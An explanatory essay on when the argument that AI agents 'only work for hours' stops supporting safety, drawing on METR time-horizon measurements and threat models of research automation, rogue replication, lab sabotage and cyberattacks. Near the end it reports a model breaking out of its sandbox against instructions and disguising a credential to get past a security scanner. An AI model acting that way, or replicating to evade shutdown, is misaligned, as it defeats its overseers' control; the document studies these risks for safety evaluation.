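# Estimating when "AI agents only work for hours" stops being a safety argument

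## The short-episode safety argument and the time-horizon measure

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that runs in a loop and takes one action after another until it finishes a task or gives up. Developers and regulators have to decide whether such agents are safe to release, and one reassurance concerns the length of the work that agents can do. They manage short jobs and fall apart on long ones, the thought goes, and a catastrophe would be a long job. Call this the short-episode argument. As premises and conclusion:

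1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI agent would have to carry through a long, coherent piece of work.
2. Present agents fail at long, coherent pieces of work.
3. So present agents cannot yet cause a catastrophe.

The argument holds only if "long" means the same length both times it is used. If agents fail at projects that take a person a month, that doesn't show they would fail at a harm that would take a person three days. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore needs a figure for the critical task length, which is the length of the shortest task that would defeat the argument if an agent could complete it. The argument's expiry date is the estimated date on which agents can complete tasks of that length at the success rate that matters.

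The short-episode argument also relies on the unstated assumption that no person is coordinating the agent's work across episodes. Someone with a harmful plan could split it into tasks of a few hours each, give them to an agent one at a time, and keep track of the whole plan themselves. The argument therefore applies much better to agents acting on their own than to people misusing them.

### An argument from inability

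Arguments of this kind appear in the literature on safety cases, the structured arguments a developer uses to try to convince an outside evaluator that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts these arguments into four types, using the analogy of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk, because the robber is in jail, because the robber does not steal, or because a trusted head of security vouches for the arrangement. The infant represents an inability argument, which holds that the system is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if someone released it openly and removed every restriction.

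To support an inability argument, a developer first has a red team, people who play the attacker, list the ways the system could bring about the outcome. The system might survive and copy itself on the internet until it had built up large funds, or break into a laboratory's servers and steal the weights (the trained parameters) of a more powerful model. These tasks presumably differ a good deal in length, which is one reason to state the short-episode argument separately for each harm. Testing them directly would be dangerous, so the red team designs harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not complete the real ones. The system must fail these proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it on human demonstrations, since a poor result might otherwise come from bad prompting or from the system concealing its abilities. It must also stay incapable for the whole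 deployment window, the period for which the evaluator approves its use.

Clymer and colleagues rate arguments from such tests as strong in practicality and in the weight of evidence they can provide, but weak in scalability. They are weak there because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will probably rest on inability and that later ones will need something else, because systems that keep improving eventually cross the dangerous thresholds.

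A safety argument that will lapse can still be good today, provided somebody monitors the margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues recommend demonstrating such a margin, meaning a gap between what the system can do and what the dangerous task requires, ideally on a continuous scale. Task length is such a scale. If the critical task length is sixteen times what agents can now manage, the margin is four doublings. Multiplying by the estimated time per doubling gives the margin in months, so one can try to estimate when the short-episode argument will lapse.

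### Drexler's bounded services and Ngo's "t-AGI"

The link between safety and short tasks is older than current agents, but it was originally about AI systems' goals rather than their inability to do longer tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each performing bounded tasks, rather than a single agent with sweeping goals of its own. On this view, a system optimized for "episodic tasks with a bounded time horizon" need not have the open-ended goals that make self-preservation or gathering resources worthwhile. Drexler's recurring example is machine translation. A translation system may benefit from broad knowledge of history and chemistry, but its goal is only to translate the current sentence. Effort on longer-term aims would be waste, which optimization can remove.

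"Time horizon" here describes how far the task extends. Drexler's argument concerns goals and should hold at any level of intelligence, so better agents do not invalidate it. Choosing to build systems with open-ended goals would undermine it, and Drexler expected that people would want some systems that plan and act in the world.

In 2023, Richard Ngo proposed "t-AGI", a measure of ability that treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across cognitive work, as a matter of degree. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-minute AGI would beat experts at looking up facts or answering questions about a short passage. A one-hour AGI would beat them at exams and short articles, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects or founding a company. Ngo ordered the systems this way because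 he thought staying coherent over time is hard, both for people and for language models, which move further from anything in their training the longer an episode lasts. The time limit t applies only to the human experts, and the AI can take as long as it needs.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, cite Ngo's proposal as earlier work and measure something close to it. To do so, they narrow the scope from most cognitive tasks to a fixed suite of tasks, nearly all from software and machine learning, and pick a success rate at which to compare agents.

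### How METR calculates a time horizon

The paper came from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with new results, defines the time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person with little prior context needs to complete the task.

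To calculate the time horizon, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks under much the same conditions as the agents. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and earn bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. The shortest tasks in the 2025 paper, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors takes eight hours.

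For most tasks, METR calculates the human time as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, leaving out failed ones. If two attempts succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the human time is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. Where METR has no usable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29% of the 228 in the enlarged suite. The others typically had about four human attempts each.

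The measure is fairly rough. In a January note on its limitations, METR (2026) estimates that using an arithmetic mean would raise the average task times by about 25%, and that taking failed attempts into account would lengthen them too. The choice of people to time matters more. When Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. The measure uses the time a new hire or freelancer would need, so by that ratio a task rated at eight human hours could take somebody who knows the code anywhere from about half an hour to a little over an hour and a half.

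Agents then attempt each of the same tasks several times (about eight in the 2025 paper, six according to METR's current page). A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the success threshold at human performance, so an attempt that gets most of the way there still counts as a failure.

What remains is to turn a table of successes and failures into one number. METR assumes that the probability of success, *p*, falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of the human time *t* rises:

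$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Each agent has its own *h* and *β*, and a computer searches for the pair that makes the observed results most likely, with less weight on tasks that belong to a large family of similar ones. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* governs how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The equation is easier to handle in terms of odds, that is, successes per failure:

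$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate, in the form that METR (2026) sets out in a March note on modelling assumptions:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80% the bracket comes to 1/0.8 − 1, which is one quarter.

Suppose that an invented agent attempts four tasks, nine times each.

| Human time | Successes out of 9 | Odds of success | 2 hours ÷ human time |
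|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 8 to 1 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 1 to 2 | 1/2 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 1 to 8 | 1/8 |

The odds fall by a factor of four each time the task gets four times longer, so *β* is 1. The odds are even at two hours, halfway between one hour and four on a logarithmic scale, so *h* is two hours. Dividing two hours by the human time gives the odds in every row. The agent's 50% horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, 30 minutes. A slope of about 1 is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes.

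Real results never line up this neatly, and small changes in them move the estimate. If the invented agent fails one more of its attempts at the easy quarter-hour tasks, succeeding seven times instead of eight, the best fit becomes *h* ≈ 99 minutes and *β* ≈ 0.81. The 80% horizon then drops by 40%, from 30 minutes to about 18.

METR found the same sensitivity with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell even though the altered results were strictly better, because failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow. Without those failures the curve can be steeper, and the suite has few tasks longer than this model's horizon to constrain the 50% point.

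Nguyen and Fithian question whether difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They refitted METR's data for 26 models with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly no longer matters for agents whose horizons are now many hours, but a similar flat stretch at longer task lengths would be hard to detect because the suite has few tasks there.

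An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can also succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a dangerous task is of a kind that the agent always completes, the safety argument fails for that task, even though the agent's average success rate is only 50%.

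METR has had to extend the suite as agents reached its upper limit, and since May 2026 it has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives the group's latest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Difficulty is still measured by how long the tasks take people.

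### Human time, run time and operator limits

Saying that an agent "works for hours" can mean that its tasks would take a person hours, that the agent itself runs for hours, or that an operator limits each session to hours. The short-episode argument uses the first meaning. METR explains on its page that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long agents can act autonomously. In the January note, METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human work, one step after another, that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, and adds that agents usually solve tasks much faster than people do.

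METR says only that agents are "several times" faster than humans, because run time varies greatly with the company that hosts the model and with the agent's setup. Some of the advantage comes from typing speed, but agents also take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have less to look up. The time horizon doesn't account for agents' speed, because the fit uses only the human times and the record of successes and failures.

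Speeding up the trading tool takes a person eight hours. An agent that works four times as fast would finish in two hours, and one that works eight times as fast would finish in one. An observer who classifies that session as a "short episode" because it lasted only an hour or two is applying the label to eight hours of human work.

An agent can also run for a long time without having a long time horizon. If it solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, it may be busy for days, but METR still counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of the agent could split the problems between them. A long task in METR's sense is hard to divide this way. A typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A report that an agent ran all weekend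 is therefore weak evidence of a long time horizon unless it also describes the work.

Operators may also impose limits that are separate from what an agent is able to do. A company may end every session after three hours, or cap the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. METR's own test runs have limits on tokens and time. Clymer and colleagues call a safety argument that rests on such a cap a control argument, because it relies on outside restraints to prevent harm. Progress in AI does not defeat it as directly as it defeats an argument based on what the agent is unable to do. A control argument of this kind fails if someone lifts the cap, if the agent finds a way around it, or if the dangerous work fits inside a session. The last possibility is easy to overlook when the cap is in clock hours, because an agent that works four times as fast as a person can do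 twelve hours of human work in a three-hour session.

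## Choosing the task length at which the argument fails

METR and others regularly measure the length of tasks that agents can complete and how fast it is growing. Hardly anyone has measured how long a task would have to be to cause a catastrophe, because researchers can't time professionals causing one. Without this critical task length, the other measurements don't yield a date when the argument fails. An evaluator has to derive it from the threat by describing the harm, listing the work it would take, and estimating how long a skilled newcomer would need for the longest part that can't be split into smaller tasks.

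The figure can be fairly rough. If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, making the critical task length *k* times longer postpones the expiry date by this many months:

$$D \log_2 k$$

With an illustrative doubling time of four months, a dispute over whether some harm would take a person 30 hours or 40 changes the estimated date by less than two months, while a dispute over whether it would take 20 hours or 200 changes it by about 13 months.

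### Automating AI research

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 was an early attempt to connect measured time horizons with particular catastrophes. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called it a big step forward in assessing whether new or near-future models pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. The evaluation covered AI research automation, agents that sustain themselves outside anyone's control, and sabotage inside an AI laboratory. In November 2025 METR repeated the analysis for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, but left out sabotage because it was struggling to decide which kinds to cover. METR regards research automation and self-sustaining agents as precursors to an AI takeover, and thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low if AI systems are capable of neither.

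METR defines research automation as AI systems speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, compared with researchers who have no AI help, or otherwise setting off a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly improves AI. METR projected the time horizon of OpenAI's models six months ahead, judged that most reasonable projections would stay under 20 hours, and concluded that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose this threat. METR thinks an expert software engineer would need more than 20 hours to rebuild a Flash video game by interacting with it, or to write an efficient solver for ultimate tic-tac-toe.

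METR puts the critical task length for automating AI research above 20 hours, a lower bound based on judgment rather than on timing people. METR drew on its experience of earlier agents in real use, which could solve hour-long coding problems but still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. The 20 hours therefore already include some allowance for messy work, so applying a later discount for messiness counts it twice.

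METR doubts a tenfold speed-up mainly because of the time review takes, and less because of task length. Reading, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time a person would have needed to write it, at least in some areas. Even if the agent writes the code instantly, the researcher can go at most ten times faster if review takes 10% of that time, and five times faster if it takes 20%.

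The same reasoning gives a way to estimate a critical task length for research, which consists of many tasks of different lengths and not one long one. Let *s* be the share of researchers' time that goes into tasks too long for agents, and *r* the time needed to review an agent's work, as a fraction of the time a person would have taken to do it. If agents' own working time costs nothing, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + r(1 - s)}$$

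Suppose a research group spends 30% of its time on tasks of up to 8 hours, 30% on tasks of 8 to 40 hours, 30% on tasks of 40 to 160 hours, and 10% on longer tasks.

| Longest task agents can do | Share of time left to people | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with 5% review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 40 hours | 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 160 hours | 10% | 10 | 6.9 |

A tenfold speed-up needs agents that can do tasks of 160 hours, about a working month, and even that isn't enough if the work needs even a little review. Doubling the group's speed takes agents that can do tasks of somewhere between 8 and 40 hours. The shares are made up, and a developer could replace them with figures from its own staff. The formula also leaves out computing power. If experiments must wait for chips, faster researchers won't help as much, and the true critical length is longer.

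The choice between doubling and tenfold matters in practice because Anthropic, the developer of Claude, now uses a doubling, having previously used hours. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. The October 2024 version set a checkpoint for AI research, which was the ability to perform "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" autonomously. A model that had not reached the checkpoint could not have crossed the more serious threshold of automating AI research, but a model that had reached it might or might not have. Anthropic deliberately set the checkpoint below the critical task length to serve as an early warning.

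Whether Claude Opus 4.6 is above or below this range depends on the success rate used. Its 50% horizon of 12 hours is above the whole range, but its 80% horizon of a little over an hour is below it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold then in force, which was roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

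Two weeks later Anthropic completely rewrote the policy. The AI research threshold became a doubling of the rate of progress, with AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April the company clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which may have to more than double to have that effect. The earlier two-to-eight-hour checkpoint was never meant to mark the point of danger. Anthropic's public log of revisions, which runs to May 2026, doesn't record what happened to the checkpoint, so it is safest to treat it as historical.

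### An agent that sustains itself

METR's other precursor is "rogue replication", the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of people, and to evade attempts to shut them down. METR also judged a 20-hour horizon insufficient for this, but didn't say what horizon would be enough. It argued that such an agent would have to work against opponents, such as police and fraud-prevention teams, and would therefore need to be much more robust and reliable, at operations much more complex than anything in the test suite.

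One component does have a rough estimate of how long it would take a human. METR lists setting up a service that runs a language model and survives hardware failures as an example of work that would take an expert more than 20 hours. An agent running on rented servers would eventually need something like this, although it could presumably start with a cruder version.

It is hard to give a figure partly because this harm has no natural end. Getting started is a project with a length, in which the agent has to find money, rent servers, move the model's weights and get everything running. The critical task length describes this stage reasonably well. It fits the work of keeping going rather badly, because the agent then repeats the same fairly short chores, and what matters is how rarely it fails at them. An agent with a 95% chance of getting through any given week has only a 36% chance of getting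 through twenty.

For both precursors, then, the threshold is best given as a range. The low end is 20 hours, the level that METR thought insufficient. The high end could be a working month of 160 hours, the length at which Ngo expected systems to be able to supervise large projects or found a company. The ends are three doublings apart, or a year at four months per doubling. METR's existing suite stops giving reliable measurements at 16 hours, so an agent may be well past the low end by the time a developer can be sure it has reached it.

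### A large cyberattack

The most concrete estimate is for cyberattacks and comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for an agent to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete all the steps, and AISI later specified that this figure refers to a human expert.

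Twenty hours is an estimate, not a measured time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives more detail on the human times for AISI's suite of narrower cyber tasks. AISI timed human experts on over a third of those tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The longest takes 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and those six have few timed attempts. Twenty hours is therefore beyond the range where AISI has many measured times to check its estimates against.

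Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was the first agent to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10. If the harm in question is an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, the critical task length is about 20 hours, and the argument that agents only work for hours stopped holding in spring 2026.

AISI's exercise is much more limited than a large attack on a serious target. It begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the agent. Irregular, a security company that tests how well models carry out long attacks, estimates in *Introducing SOLVE+* that a complete operation would take an expert weeks or months. Like AISI's figure, this is an expert judgment, and it is a broad one. Two working months are 320 hours, which is 16 times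 AISI's figure, or four doublings. Most of the difference presumably comes from scope, so "a cyberattack" is too vague a description to attach a length to.

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no weakness planted for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of model usage, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

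These run times can't be reliably converted into a human time, because they depend on the agent and the critical task length shouldn't. If agents work four times as fast as people, 15.4 hours of run time would correspond to about 62 human hours, but the same conversion for GPT-6 Astra gives 170 hours for the same task. The five months that AISI spent designing, building and securing the range also don't indicate how long a person would need to break into it.

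Zero Energy does make the missing security in The Last Ones less reassuring. In April it was reasonable to say that agents had succeeded only on networks with weak controls and a planted way in. Now they have succeeded without either, at least in a simulation. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. There is now little support for arguing that agents are unable to attack a single company, whatever the exact time a human would need. For an attack on a country's power supply, for example, there is no comparable exercise with a human completion time, so a developer would have to fall back on Irregular's figure of weeks or months.

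### Whether the harm has to be one long task

All these figures rest on the assumption that the harm is one long task. It may instead resemble the thousand mathematics problems, which don't count as a long task because they are so easy to divide up. Another of METR's examples is searching for needles in a haystack of ten million words. If a harmful project has this structure, the relevant length is that of the longest piece that cannot be split, rather than the total.

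Looking for one badly protected organization among thousands is a haystack search of this kind, because each check is short and independent of the others. A harm that consists of many small attacks, such as fraud against large numbers of people, can be divided just as easily. Its critical task length is the length of a single attack, so the short-episode argument offers almost no protection against it.

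Work that has to happen in order is harder to divide, because whoever does the next piece needs to know what came before. Notes can carry some of this information, and sometimes the state of the world carries it without notes. RAND's study of cyber agents, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reports that one model used progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money. The second model could start from a system that the first had already broken into.

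Still, handing work on has drawbacks, and The Last Ones gives some idea of how large they are. Its 20 hours of work are divided into 32 steps, an average of 37.5 minutes each. If the steps were really separate, an agent with a horizon of a few hours should complete most of them and, with some luck, all 32. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks, averaged 16 steps. No model completed all 32 before Mythos Preview, so dividing the plan into short steps on paper did not bring it within reach of earlier models. Some steps may be much longer than average. Small risks of failure also add up, so an agent with a 95% chance of success at each step would complete all 32 only 19% of the time.

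METR found another sign that working from notes hurts performance when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. One scaffold used automatic compaction, which replaces the record of earlier work with a summary when the record grows too long. The summary is in effect a note the agent leaves for itself. The model seemed to do worse with this scaffold than with METR's usual one. The evidence is weak because the task sets differed slightly and METR had spent much less effort refining the compaction scaffold. It may also be out of date, since models have improved a great deal since late 2025.

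Shortening the critical task length because an agent can plan and take notes would count those abilities twice. A measured time horizon already includes whatever planning and note-taking the agent did during the test, so if better notes let it complete longer tasks, its horizon rises. The possibility of splitting the harmful project into shorter tasks deserves a separate adjustment if the project divides more easily than the test tasks, which METR chose for being hard to divide, or if a person or another system coordinates the work in a way the test did not allow.

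Here is how the adjustment works for an invented cyber operation that would take one person 200 hours.

| Stage | Human time | How it divides | Longest piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for a suitable target | 80 hours | 40 candidates, checked separately | 2 hours |
| Preparing software | 60 hours | Six parts built to a written plan | 10 hours |
| Working through the target's network | 40 hours | One handover, after 16 hours | 25 hours |
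| Sorting the stolen data | 20 hours | One-hour batches | 1 hour |

In the network stage, each discovery determines what to try next, so the situation is simple enough to write down at only one point. The worker who takes over then has 24 hours of work left and needs an hour to read the notes, so the critical task length is 25 hours. This is an eighth of the 200-hour total, or three doublings less. At four months per doubling, the argument fails a year earlier than it would if the critical length were 200 hours.

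The critical length of 25 hours depends on the assumption about the handover. If the notes turn out to be useless and one worker has to do the entire network stage, the critical length rises to 40 hours and the argument holds for almost three months longer. If a human criminal does that stage and leaves the rest to agents, the longest piece left for an agent takes 10 hours, so the argument fails about five months sooner.

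The table also leaves out coordination. With no person involved, an agent has to divide the project, check each piece and decide what to do when one fails. This job may be hard to split because it involves keeping track of everything else. If it would take a person 30 hours, then the critical length is 30 hours. Checking is the most important part, because although it is immediately obvious whether a login works, a wrong conclusion about a network's layout may go unnoticed until several later pieces depend on it.

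Some harms are much easier to divide into short tasks than others. A cyber operation divides quite well because many of its stages end in something that visibly works or doesn't. Irregular describes such an operation as a series of "atomic tasks", each a focused problem in a single field, and reports that a group of autonomous agents recently sustained an intrusion from start to finish over several days. The upkeep of a self-sustaining agent is already a series of short chores. Hiding is harder to divide because a careless act by any one copy can expose all the others.

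Much of the engineering in AI research can run in parallel, but deciding which line of work to pursue depends on an understanding that people build up over months and rarely write down. A tenfold speed-up leaves at most 10% of the original time for people, so agents would also have to take over much of the work of making these decisions, unless it is a very small share of the total.

Sabotage inside an AI company may be the easiest threat to divide into short tasks. METR warns that agents could sabotage work at AI developers, or at other institutions that use them heavily, even if they can't automate research or replicate. An agent that writes code there all day might need only minutes to introduce a fault. Copies of one model could add to each other's sabotage without communicating if they all had the same tendency to do it. It is much less clear whether scattered small faults would add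 up to a catastrophe, but a developer worried about this threat shouldn't base its safety argument on task length.

### Short tests and long runs

A further assumption is that an agent that behaves well in short tests will keep behaving well when it works for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) provides evidence against this. It describes an internal general-purpose model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When a limited group of staff began to use the model under monitoring, they saw unwanted behavior that the company's existing evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access.

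In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest rules asked for a public submission, and the model followed the rules. It took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment meant to keep it off the open internet), then broke out and submitted its results. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea and used it in a series of record-setting entries.

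In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential so the scanner would no longer recognize it. OpenAI concluded that monitors have to look at where a whole sequence of actions is heading, because each step can look acceptable on its own.

Probability partly explains why short tests miss such things. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something seriously wrong in any hour of running. An evaluator who runs 200 one-hour tests has an 82% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. A single 100-hour run has almost a 10% chance of going wrong. The hourly risk also may not stay constant. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

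This is the best evidence in the account that length itself was part of the problem. The rest is harder to interpret, because the new model differed from its predecessors in persistence, training and how long it ran, and OpenAI gives no failure rates for short and long runs of the same model. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

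The account raises two problems for the short-episode argument. First, developers can't assume that a good record on short tasks will hold once agents can do long ones, so older behavioral tests may not be able to replace the argument when it expires. Second, the escape from the sandbox took about an hour of run time, which might correspond to several hours of human work but hardly to a month.

The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also caused harm before anyone had measured a month-long time horizon. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. This was one of several such incidents across the sector, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute paused its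 riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened its security. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and a month may still be the right critical task length for catastrophic harm. But the short-episode argument no longer holds for harm on the scale of these incidents.

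## Estimating the current time horizon

Larger harms than these have critical task lengths of 20 hours to two working months, and their expiry dates depend on agents' current time horizon. A projection starts from the 50% time horizon of the best agent measured so far and the release date of its model. The release date is the right one to use because METR often publishes a measurement weeks or months later, when better models may already exist.

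The table gives METR's values for leading models since GPT-5. The GPT-5 values come from METR's report on that model, as copied by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The rest come from the data file behind METR's page as it stood on October 6, 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
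|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
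| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR computes the intervals by resampling task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and refitting the curve. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the interval accounts for uncertainty from which tasks are in the suite, probably the largest source, but not for errors in the human times. METR noted in January that intervals have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction. For GPT-5, that would mean roughly 1.1 to 4.6 hours.

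A trend line through several models gives a safer estimate of the current time horizon than any single measurement, including the record. When measurements are this noisy, the highest of several is more likely to be too high than too low. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but only about half that for Gemini 3.1 Pro from the same month and GPT-5.4 from the next month, though some of the difference may be real.

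### Where the older suite runs out

To show that an agent's horizon is below some length, METR needs tasks of about that length or longer that the agent fails, but it has few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. After METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, only five of its 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, and none took over 30.

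For example, suppose two agents both have a slope of 1, but one has a horizon of 30 hours and the other 120. Their odds of success on a 16-hour task are 30/16 and 120/16, or probabilities of 65% and 88%. On five such tasks, the weaker agent would succeed on about 3.3 on average and the stronger one on about 4.4, a difference of about one task even though their horizons are two doublings apart. Extra attempts at the same five tasks are of limited help in telling the agents apart, because agents often succeed every time on one task and fail every time on another.

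Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model for which this problem was severe. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated human times above eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, gave the interval for the model's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The later data file has 60.6 hours as the upper end, a change too small to matter.

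Suppose a harm has a critical task length of 160 hours and horizons double every four months. Counting from February 2026, a true horizon of 12 hours puts the expiry date in May 2027. If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the argument lasts until about October 2027, and if it was 66 hours, the argument had already failed by July 2026. The interval for one model's horizon therefore gives expiry dates almost 15 months apart.

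The estimate also shifts with small changes to the data. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that one task more or less could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20. Those two values are 1.3 doublings apart, so a single task could shift the expiry date by about five months.

In March, METR lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 14.5 hours to 12 after finding a mistake in its software. A penalty on steep slopes had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models. METR then recalculated the horizons using only its private tasks, since a model might have seen the public ones in training. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

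Nearly all of that drop came from a few public machine-learning research tasks on which the model did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. If so, 7 hours is no more correct than 12, because both figures come from running the same model on different but reasonable selections of tasks.

Other reasonable choices of curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The lower estimates generally stay within the published intervals, so the intervals deserve more attention than the point estimates. METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, and the 17.4 hours in the data file adds very little information.

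### METR's extended suite

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, making it possible to measure agents whose time horizons the older suite could only place above 16 hours. But the longer tasks are less closely tied to measured human performance. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates.

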